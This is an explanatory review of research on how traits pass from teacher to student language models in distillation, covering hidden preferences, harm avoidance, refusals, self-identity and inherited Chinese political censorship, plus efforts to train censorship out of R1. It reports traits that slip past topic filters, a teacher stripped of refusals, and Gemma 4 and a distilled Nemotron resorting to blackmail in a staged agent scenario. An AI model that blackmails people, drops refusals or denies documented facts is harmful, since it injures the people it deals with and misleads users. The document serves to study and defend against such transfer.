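Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different random starting weights or a different order of pretraining text. They counted a training run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

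When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When both the starting weights and the order of the text differed, 19 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which also differ in architecture, 14 percent succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points, though one run reached 18.9. Counting the failures, the typical run between different models changed even less. Transfer through number lists therefore does not require a shared start, but it is usually very weak without one.

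Ordinary text gives a teacher's preference more ways to reach a student. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a particular preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answer everyday instructions. They removed answers that mentioned the country or in which another model detected a hint of the preference. Students from other model families still acquired it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and models could often identify these traces by reading the answers. At least some of this transfer therefore depended on meaning that the filter had missed.

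### Opinions learned from task answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested opinions instead of favorite animals. They took questions from American opinion surveys on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to lean toward one group or the other, and had each version answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task collections: sentence puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on those answers, which contained no survey questions.

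They measured opinions with an agreement score. If a model gives the first group's majority answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees with both groups equally often, and answers that match neither group don't count. The preference gap is the difference between two students that learned from opposite teachers:

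$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \mathrm{Agr}(S^{+}) - \mathrm{Agr}(S^{-})$$

Suppose both students answer 100 questions. The student of the Democratic-leaning teacher gives the Democratic answer to 47, the Republican answer to 43 and some other answer to 10, so its score is 47/90, or 0.522. The student of the Republican-leaning teacher gives 44 Democratic and 46 Republican answers, so its score is 44/90, or 0.489. A difference of three answers in 100 therefore produces a preference gap of 0.033, or 3.3 points.

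The real gaps were about that size. The teachers differed by an average of 62.8 points on questions that their opinion training had covered. Among the students, the gap was 5.6 points for OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, the only Chinese student. The average gap was positive for every student, task collection, pair of groups and method of training the teacher.

Among the pairs of groups, the effect was largest for religion. Among the training methods, it was largest when teachers learned their opinions from example answers and then reinforcement learning. It was smallest when the examples were followed by preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

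The consistent direction is good evidence that something passes from teacher to student, but it may not be an opinion in the usual sense. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options for models trained directly on the surveys, the measured preference mostly reversed too. Those models had partly learned to favor high or low option numbers. A student could inherit that tendency and appear to hold an opinion only because of the order of the survey's answers. Transfer also occurred through mathematics solutions, which have no answer options, but the test of the student still used numbered options.

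The setup also differed from commercial distillation. The teachers' wrong answers stayed in the training data, and the Qwen student's math accuracy fell from 69 to 30 percent.

### Caution and risk-taking learned from correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to what a company would do, because they kept only correct answers and their students generally became better at the task. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios to make two versions, one harm-avoiding and one harm-accepting. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead. Both then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions with full working. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly,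 so the students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Each test scenario made the student choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B avoided the risk in 58.7 percent of scenarios after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31.0 percent after training on the harm-accepting teacher's, a gap of 27.7 points. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the gap was 23.5 points. The two students trained from each model scored about equally well on new science questions.

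Those gaps were the largest from three training runs. The other two runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The Granite results are better evidence of transfer between countries' models, because Alibaba made both the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B. Even Granite's smallest gap is several times larger than any average gap Liu and colleagues found. The harm-avoiding students also became more reluctant to act when only property was at stake, so they learned general caution more than finer judgment about harm.

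A company would rarely distill a deliberately reckless teacher, but the unmodified teacher, Qwen3-32B, also changed its students. Training on its ordinary answers raised Granite's harm avoidance from 24 to 45 percent, closer to the teacher's 51 percent. Some of that rise could come from learning to reason at greater length, so the comparison between opposite teachers better isolates the effect of the teacher's values.

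To find what carried the difference, Tang and Yen examined divergence tokens, a concept from earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on number lists. At each position in an answer, they gave both teachers the text so far and recorded each one's most likely next token. A divergence token is one that was the top prediction of the teacher that wrote the answer but not of the other teacher. About 2 percent of tokens were divergence tokens. Most were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, and none of the most frequent ones related to harm. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35 percent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the other teacher's.

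Excluding those tokens from training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had no such effect. A tiny part of the text therefore transmits much, but not all, of the disposition.

The disposition also transferred through on-policy distillation, in which the student does not train on text written by the teacher. Harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B was 35.8 percent with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4 percent with the harm-accepting one. For Granite, the figures were 42.5 and 33.4 percent. Granite divides text into different tokens from the teacher, which standard on-policy distillation cannot handle, so Tang and Yen compared the two models' probabilities over matching stretches of text. Granite's science accuracy fell in all of these runs, which suggests that the method did not work well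 as distillation.

Teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a French model, produced weaker results. The gap was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Mistral's Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. A shared developer doesn't seem to be the explanation, since Ministral-8B changed less than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

The students also showed no consistent difference on two benchmarks that measure whether models refuse harmful requests. But the teachers hadn't differed on these benchmarks either, because their training changed how they weighed risks and barely changed their refusals. The result shows that a change in one disposition need not spread to others, but it doesn't test whether refusals transfer.

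### How much gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, did test refusals. They suppressed a teacher's refusals by altering its activations, had it answer harmless prompts and trained a fresh copy of the same model on about 1,000 or fewer of the answers. They then measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with. Their transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's change that appears in the student:

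$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the percentages of harmful requests with which the teacher and student comply, and the control student learns from the unaltered teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's compliance rose from 4 to 92 percent. Its student complied with 60 percent of harmful requests and the control student with 6 percent, so the ratio was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

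With Llama-2-7B, by contrast, when the teacher complied with 45 percent of the requests, its student complied with only 5 percent. Once the teacher complied with nearly everything, the student's compliance rate rose to between 25 and 32 percent of the teacher's. Konig and colleagues discarded only garbled answers, so the remaining text may still have had an unusually compliant tone.

The same calculation works for the experiments with opposite teachers if the difference between the students is divided by the difference between their teachers. The table uses three-run averages where Tang and Yen provide them.

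| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Teachers' difference (points) | Students' difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konig and colleagues, refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | Same model | 88 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Konig and colleagues, refusals | Llama-2-7B | Same model | 93 | 23 | 0.25 |
| Tang and Yen, harm avoidance | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4 | 23.2 | 0.74 |
| Tang and Yen, harm avoidance | Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 31.4 | 19.6 | 0.62 |
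| Tang and Yen, harm avoidance | Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 31.4 | 15.2 | 0.48 |
| Tang and Yen, harm avoidance | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.8 | 13.6 | 0.51 |
| Tang and Yen, harm avoidance | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Granite-4.1-8B | 26.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, opinions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-1B | 62.8 | 5.6 | 0.09 |
| Liu and colleagues, opinions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

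The traits and tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But Granite took on more of an unrelated Qwen teacher's disposition than Llama-2 took on from a copy of itself, which the theorem gives no reason to expect. The amount of text may explain part of the contrast with the opinion experiment. Tang and Yen trained each student on nearly 4 million tokens of worked answers, whereas in two of Liu and colleagues' three task collections, each answer was a single option label. A distillation campaign that collects full reasoning is more like Tang and Yen's experiment.

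### Students that name their teacher's maker

A student can also pick up its teacher's identity. After training on 1,000 human-written answers to everyday questions, the open base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8 percent of its replies to questions about its identity. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the same everyday questions, it did so in 52.8 percent, even though the researchers had removed all answers that named a model or its developer. It identified as a GPT model in 70.5 percent of replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5 percent after training on the human answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

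The likely reason is that recent pretraining text contains many chatbot conversations, from which a base model learns to associate Claude's writing style with its name. Training the model on that style then leads it to use the name too. Rewriting Claude's answers in clipped "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. This also explains how identity can pass between model families that don't share starting weights, since both models have learned from text about the same well-known chatbots.

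However, such training can change the name a model uses for itself without changing its values. One Qwen model often called itself Claude afterward but still described Taiwan as part of China. These results come from single training runs and 22 identity questions, so small differences between models are unreliable.

### What filtering by topic can catch

A developer who wants a foreign model's skills without its values might delete every answer on a sensitive topic. This removes refusals, state-approved answers and open statements of opinion. It can also remove subtler hints if whoever reviews the data knows what to look for, as the later work on Draganov and colleagues' data showed. Topic filters cannot detect a preference that shows only in how often a model uses ordinary words or numbers.

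Gisler and colleagues tested this by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. They had an animal-loving GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points, and for eagles by 11.1, compared with a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

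The effect was almost the same when the original sentences disparaged the animal, such as by calling dolphins vicious bullies. A dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of these sentences still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. But the effect was weak for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls. The teacher and student were also the same model, so the experiment cannot show that paraphrases carry preferences from one country's models to another's.

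Tang and Yen had a different model rewrite the teachers' answers before training, which should remove the teacher's choice of words. The gap in harm avoidance remained in every combination of rewriter and student. For Granite, it ranged from 7 to 22 points, depending on the rewriter. In the case they examined closely, the rewriter had kept more than 90 percent of the words at the original divergence tokens. Rewriting also introduced some of the rewriter's own tendencies, so a developer who uses it to remove one foreign influence may add another.

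Excluding divergence tokens works better, but finding them requires the token probabilities of both the teacher and a comparable model without the unwanted trait. A developer who buys answers from a closed model has neither. In on-policy distillation, there is no text from the teacher to filter.

Later safety training helps only partly. Tang and Yen trained their students to prefer safer answers, which raised harm avoidance in all of them. But Granite still scored only 66 percent with a harm-accepting teacher, compared with 73 percent with the unmodified Qwen model as its teacher.

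Testing the teacher beforehand is useful but can mislead. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that expressed it. Moving the statements of that preference from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias. A developer therefore has to test the student as well, and test it for the particular value that matters. In *Imprinting*, students that differed by about 20 points in their willingness to risk harming people showed no consistent difference on standard refusal tests.

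## Whether Chinese censorship passes into models built from Chinese ones

Two experiments from July 2026 tested whether political censorship passes from a Chinese teacher model to an American student model, and they got opposite results. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to help train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and found none of DeepSeek's censorship in the student. Arthur Conmy, then an independent researcher, trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and that student denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in a test on topics sensitive in China.

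The news site Semafor reports that American companies increasingly customize or distill cheap Chinese models, and that US officials fear wide use of these models could gradually shift American opinion toward Beijing's views.

### A student trained on finance problems

CTGT wanted a model better at financial calculations such as option pricing. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment on the forum Hacker News, posting as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. When GPT-OSS made a mistake on a finance problem, CTGT's software found the first wrong step and inserted a short hint there. GPT-OSS continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek wrote the hints for one version of the model, and GPT-OSS wrote its own for a second version, used as a comparison.

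*AI Model Distillation Safety*, a summary of CTGT's report by the security company Penligent, lists the training data as 220 prompts, 176 examples of the kind just described, and 181 complete answers for ordinary fine-tuning. None of the data dealt with sensitive Chinese topics.

To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. Each pair has one question about a sensitive Chinese topic and a similar one about another country, such as the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from different American companies scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, from 0 to 100. Subtracting that score from 100 gives an avoidance score $A$, and the gap for a pair is

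$$G = A_{\text{China}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

A model that is vague or ignorant about everything scores badly on both questions, so its gap stays near zero. A large gap means the model avoids Chinese topics in particular. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's avoidance score was about 71 for the Chinese questions and 26 for the others, a gap of 45 points. CTGT ran the model on its own machines after an outside service blocked some of the questions, so the gap comes from the weights, not a filter. GPT-OSS's gap was 0.4 points before training and 0.3 after training with its own hints.

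Gorlla reports that every student stayed within 1 point of its base model. By Penligent's figures, the student with DeepSeek's hints had a gap of −1.4, 1.8 points from its base but in the opposite direction from DeepSeek. Neither set of results shows any sign of inherited censorship. When CTGT asked about the detention of Uyghurs, DeepSeek replied that there was no evidence of camps, while the student described "internment-type facilities".

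Censorship had little opportunity to transfer in this experiment, though, because DeepSeek contributed only hints and GPT-OSS wrote the text that followed them. DeepSeek's hints also taught the student hardly any more finance than the student's own hints did. In three training runs, the two students' scores on a 238-question finance test differed by only one or two questions. If DeepSeek's hints made so little difference in finance, the subject they were about, it would be surprising if they had changed the student's answers to political questions.

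Several forum readers objected that no one should expect a finance dataset to carry censorship. Gorlla replied that most companies distill for narrow tasks like this one, and that the experiment was meant to test whether unrelated data carries a teacher model's habits. That is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of what those companies do, but one pair of models can't support the much broader claim in the post's title. CTGT lists models with a common origin as an important untested case and plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student.

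CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells customized models to banks and other regulated businesses, which Gorlla described to Semafor as "stuck in paralysis" over whether to use models with Chinese origins. CTGT's current products do not use Chinese models, but it would have more to sell if customers and regulators became less wary of them. Gorlla's team has discussed the work with US officials. CTGT published its questions, the models' answers and the judges' scores, so outsiders can check the scoring. Visitors to its website can also ask the teacher and students a few of their own questions and compare the answers side by side. But CTGT did not release the students' trained weights, so nobody else can rerun the full comparison.

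### A student trained on general answers

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, chose Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher because it was the most censored model in an existing test of honesty about China. An AI judge rated it as actively lying about 44 percent of the time. Qwen answered 20,000 prompts from the general-purpose collection used to post-train OLMo 3, an open American model. Conmy then trained Llama-3.2-3B on those answers in a single pass, using a low-rank adapter. This version of Llama had only been pretrained, so it had never learned to answer questions as a chatbot does.

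The test had 90 questions, each with a list of documented facts. Another AI model judged what share of those facts the student actively denied. Before training, Llama denied about 1 percent. Conmy had Claude Haiku 4.5 check all 20,000 training examples and removed the 4 it flagged as sensitive in China. The student trained on the rest still denied about 35 percent of the facts.

The transfer ratio from the refusal experiments gives a rough comparison:

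$$\tau = \frac{35-1}{44-1} \approx 0.79$$

That is slightly above the highest ratio for harm avoidance, 0.74, even though the student comes from a different country and company. But the ratio compares the student with an untrained model instead of one trained by an honest teacher, so it may include changes that any teacher would cause.

It is still unclear which training data transferred the censorship. Conmy mentions that early follow-up work suggests it was general political content. For example, an answer about protest or press freedom elsewhere would pass a filter for Chinese topics but could still teach the student how Qwen treats governments and their critics. In that case, the student would be generalizing from visible content, and a developer could prevent the transfer by removing all political content from the training set. If the censorship also passes through recipes and programming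 questions, no topic filter would stop it.

The student might also learn to identify as Qwen and then imitate how a Chinese model would answer. One reader of Gorlla's post reported the reverse effect, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro discussed Tiananmen more than half the time after being told it was Claude. Conmy tested this explanation on a different trait, the distressed tone that Google's Gemma 3 takes on when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. A Qwen student trained on Gemma's answers picked up some of that tone. Removing every answer that named Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its tone remained just as distressed. Identity therefore doesn't explain that trait, but nobody has run the same check for censorship.

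### What could explain the difference

The two experiments have little in common beyond a Chinese teacher and an American student.

| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B, already post-trained | Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained only |
| Prompts | 220, all on finance | 20,000, on general subjects |
| Teacher's contribution | Short hints | Complete answers |
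| Measure | Extra avoidance on Chinese topics | Share of documented facts denied |
| Teacher's score | 45 points | About 44% |
| Student before training | 0.4 points | About 1% |
| Student after training | −1.4 points | About 35% |

CTGT and Conmy used very different amounts of text. CTGT's hinted examples come to about 176 × 100 = 17,600 tokens. If its 181 complete answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would bring the total to about 200,000. Conmy does not give a token count for Qwen's answers, but Gemma's answers to the same number of prompts came to 18 million tokens. If Qwen's were about as long, Conmy's student learned from about 90 times as much text as CTGT's, all of it written by the teacher.

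The breadth of the material probably matters too. Unlike a hint about a discount rate, answers to 20,000 general requests show how a model gives advice, describes history and handles disagreement.

The students also started from different points. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to answer questions about politics, and nothing in the finance data trained it to do otherwise. Conmy's Llama had no such training, so it learned how to answer questions only from Qwen's answers. When asked about Tiananmen, it had to generalize from how Qwen answered questions on other subjects. Llama is also 40 times smaller than GPT-OSS, and a small model may have learned too little about an event to contradict a false account of it.

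But a large student that has already been post-trained can still pick up its teacher's traits, as another of Conmy's experiments shows. Gemma 4 uses blackmail almost every time in a staged scenario where an AI agent finds emails about an affair. Conmy trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a post-trained model with 120 billion parameters, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5 to 26 percent, averaged over three training runs. A pretrained-only Qwen model with 9 billion parameters never went above 1 percent after the same training. Blackmail by an agent is very different from denying facts about China, so the comparison is loose. Still, a student about as large as CTGT's picked up a trait from another developer's model through broad data, which makes the breadth and amount of data the more likely explanation for the contrast.

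The choice of measure could explain part of the difference between Conmy's result and CTGT's. Conmy asked only about topics on which honesty conflicts with the Chinese government's position, which may have exaggerated the result. A small model that has just learned to answer confidently may deny facts because it doesn't know them, and this looks the same as censorship unless the model is also asked matching questions about other countries. CTGT's paired questions separate the two. However, CTGT's judges marked answers down for distorting facts as well as for omitting them, so they are unlikely to have missed a student that denied a third of the record.

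### DeepSeek's own distilled models

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Four started from Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the prompts that R1 censors.

To build that set, the team derived 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that Chinese platforms or officials had removed and the news organization China Digital Times had archived. They then searched large collections of Reddit and Twitter posts for questions on those topics. About 90 percent of the final 10,030 prompts came from these posts, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. The set was built so that R1's own rate on it is 100 percent.

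The six distilled models each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the prompts, or about 15 to 30 questions, most of them about the Tiananmen massacre. In one response, a model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to answer. The rates were 0.26 to 0.30 percent for the four models built on Qwen and 0.15 to 0.25 percent for the two built on Llama, so starting from a Chinese model made almost no difference on this measure.

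These results seem to conflict with Conmy's, since DeepSeek used 40 times as many examples. One likely reason is that R1's censorship usually depends on skipping its visible reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues forced R1 to begin reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.9 percent of the same prompts. DeepSeek used distillation to teach its student models to reason, and a student that has learned to reason before every answer has also learned not to skip reasoning the way R1 does when it censors. Conmy, by contrast, switched reasoning off for both teacher and student.

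Naseh and colleagues also counted only stock answers and refusals, so a distilled model that reasons at length but leaves out the deaths would pass their test and fail Conmy's. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) report a form of censorship they call "thought suppression" in models distilled from R1. The low rates are therefore good evidence that R1's stock answers mostly disappeared in distillation, but weaker evidence that the distilled models describe Chinese politics accurately.

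### The effect of a few targeted examples

The near absence of stock answers could mean that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained few of them. Naseh and colleagues tested how many a model would need to be trained on to start giving such answers itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with up to 30 prompts about Taiwan and R1's censored answers to them, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

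Adding ten examples led to censored answers on 82 percent of those 200 questions, and adding thirty raised the share to 95.5 percent. When the examples used a fixed refusal sentence instead of R1's stock answers, ten were enough to reach 98.5 percent, perhaps because identical text is easier to learn.

The student's abilities barely suffered. With 30 added examples it scored 81.2 percent on a math test, compared with 84.6 percent for a student with none, and it did slightly better on graduate-level science questions. A company that checked only such scores would notice nothing wrong. But the censorship also spread to Chinese topics other than Taiwan, and the student began to answer some ordinary science questions without its usual reasoning, which a careful tester might spot.

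Qwen2.5 is itself a Chinese model, so the examples may have revived positions that Alibaba had already trained into it. An American student might need more of them. Conmy's experiment with Llama helps here. Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China, added them to the 20,000 general ones, and varied only which model answered them:

| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| 20,000 general prompts, answered by Qwen | About 35% |
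| The same, plus 660 China prompts answered by Qwen | About 48% |
| The same, plus 660 China prompts answered by Google's Gemma 3 | About 5% |

The student trained on Qwen's answers to the extra prompts denied about as many facts as Qwen itself, while the one trained on Gemma's answers came close to the rate of honest models. The 660 prompts made up only about 3 percent of the data, almost the same proportion as the 30 Taiwan examples in the other experiment.

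Supplying honest answers on sensitive topics therefore reduces censorship much more than deleting those topics. If the topics are deleted, the student still generalizes from the rest of Qwen's answers, whereas honest answers train it to respond differently. Blackmail followed the same pattern. Removing the 844 role-play prompts from Gemma's training set left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26 percent, but having a Qwen chat model answer them instead cut it to 9 percent. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the earlier study of Google's Gemini that Conmy built on, also traced two unwanted traits to small sets of prompts. Using a different teacher for those prompts removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not.

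This remedy requires the developer to know which topics to cover. Someone who adds honest answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan may not think to add any about a local land dispute or a jailed lawyer. Conmy did not test how much the 660 answers help on subjects they don't cover.

### Japanese models retrained from Qwen

A company that retrains a Chinese model's weights, instead of distilling its answers, starts with whatever censorship those weights contain. Even a pretrained-only version can already be censored. Conmy first tried the pretrained-only version of Qwen3.5-9B as the student and found that it already censored Chinese topics, so it could not be used to measure transfer.

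The best evidence from commercial models comes from Japan, where Qwen is popular because it handles Japanese well and has a permissive license. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek models by July 2025. Together, the 19 models had more than 133,000 downloads. The companies typically continue pretraining the Chinese models on Japanese text and then fine-tune them.

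Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these models, all based on Qwen, alongside 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model 300 questions in Chinese, covering subversion, national security and separatism. The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for checking compliance with China's rules. The researchers then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

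| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Four Japanese models built on Qwen, average | 11.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |
| Japanese model A | 0% |
| Japanese model B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |

The Japanese average combines very different results. The nine Qwen models in the test ranged from 30 to 67 percent, so model D still behaved like an ordinary Qwen model, while A and B had apparently lost the habit completely. All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not determine why the results differed. Some companies may have started from Qwen's chat versions and others from its pretrained-only versions, since both kinds appear among the 19 models. Outsiders cannot check this because the researchers withheld the names of the four models they tested.

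The refusal counts are a crude measure of political censorship. Models from elsewhere would also decline many of the questions, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. One of the Llama models refused 21 percent of the questions, more than Japanese model C. The count also misses answers that recite Beijing's position without an apology, because they contain none of the phrases counted as refusals. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and confirmed that models A and B had become much less political.

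Some answers from Models C and D are stronger evidence than the percentages. Model C called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. Model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". An American or Japanese developer would have no reason to train a model to say these things, so the answers almost certainly came from Qwen.

Some of the 19 models were registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and its industrial research agency. Ito and Takaguchi advise caution with that label.

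### What a decisive test would need

The results so far come from different teachers, students, data and measures, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. A better experiment would use one Chinese teacher and one American model family, and change one factor at a time. It would train a pretrained-only and a post-trained version of the student on three sets of answers of equal length: answers to finance problems, to general requests, and to general requests with all politics removed. The last set would show whether Conmy's result depends on visible political content.

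Every student would also need a twin that learned from an honest teacher's answers to the same prompts. This matters because an American model may lean toward Beijing before any distillation. CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models*, from a research center at New York University, found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one open training collection that match state-coordinated media. With $D$ as the share of documented facts that a student denies, the effect of the censoring teacher would be

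$$E = \big(D^{\text{China}}_{\text{censoring}} - D^{\text{other}}_{\text{censoring}}\big) - \big(D^{\text{China}}_{\text{honest}} - D^{\text{other}}_{\text{honest}}\big)$$

The subtraction inside each pair of brackets removes the effect of general ignorance, as CTGT's matched questions do. Subtracting the result for the honest teacher's students removes effects that any teacher would have caused. CTGT's figures nearly fit this design if we use its self-taught student in place of the honest twin and measure avoidance instead of denial. The result is −1.4 − 0.3 = −1.7 points, which again shows no sign of transfer. We can't apply the formula to Conmy's results because they come from a single set of questions about China.

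A test for inherited censorship would have to ask questions in Chinese as well as English. Conmy found that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, answers fairly honestly in English but censors far more in Chinese. R1 censored 99.6 percent of Naseh and colleagues' prompts when they were translated into Chinese, but only 61 percent in Farsi. A student model that passes an English test could therefore still have picked up censorship that appears in another language.

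Each combination would also need several training runs because results vary. The blackmail rate in Conmy's three Nemotron runs ranged from 21 to 31 percent. Three runs for each combination of two student versions, three prompt sets and two teachers would make 36 runs. In the experiment on Gemma's distressed tone, Conmy paid about $3 to generate the answers and $30 to train a model with 9 billion parameters on them. At that price, all 36 runs would cost about $1,200, excluding the cost of judging the answers. Repeating them with a student the size of GPT-OSS-120B would cost considerably more but would show whether CTGT's result holds when the teacher writes complete answers on every subject.

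## Removing political constraints from Chinese open-weight models

A company that wants to build on a Chinese open-weight model can try to train the censorship out of it. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, and Microsoft did the same in April. Both companies' versions answer almost every question that R1 avoids. Establishing that the answers are accurate is harder. A Qwen model that no longer refused questions about 1989 still agreed that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China.

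### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's list of steps. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize text on those topics in several languages, and used it to search users' questions. It kept questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had agreed to let the company train on, and discarded any containing personal information. This left 40,000 prompts, or about 130 per topic.

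Each prompt then needed an accurate answer and the reasoning behind it, which Perplexity described as one of its biggest challenges. The company did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. If another AI model wrote them, R1 1776 is partly a distilled model and may have picked up that model's tendencies.

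Finally, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and new answers using Nvidia's NeMo training software, as eWeek reports. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* adds that Perplexity released the weights under a license that allows commercial use.

To test R1 1776, Perplexity collected more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitized answer. On Perplexity's mathematics and reasoning tests, R1 1776 did about as well as R1. In the model card, Perplexity describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". A test of evasion can't support that description, because a model can answer directly and still be wrong.

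### What outside tests found

The retraining that produced R1 1776 clearly succeeded at ending refusals. Naseh and colleagues sent the model all 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censors, and it did not refuse or give a stock answer to any of them. Microsoft, which was releasing a competing model, found that R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages.

R1 1776 did less well on accuracy. Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge whether its answers or those of the original R1 were more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original in 58 percent of comparisons, and o3 chose it in 62.5 percent. The original's answers were also closer to those of a third OpenAI model about 70 percent of the time.

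The judges only compared pairs of answers, so these figures do not measure how many of either model's answers were correct. All three judges are models from the same company and may share blind spots. One example suggests how the retraining could have made answers less accurate. When asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false and found the original R1's account more accurate. R1 1776 started from R1's weights, so a lack of knowledge in the starting model probably does not explain these mistakes. Training on Perplexity's new answers may have taught R1 1776 to write confidently in a set pattern, even where the details were wrong.

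The way a company runs a model can also bring censorship back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for topics a model refuses, instead of working through a fixed list. They applied it to a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered questions on all ten groups of politically sensitive topics in the comparison, including human rights, Taiwan and COVID-19. It refused all ten after compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.

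One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full version but was running the compressed one for its paying customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service and found no censorship, perhaps because they collected their answers after the fix or from the larger model.

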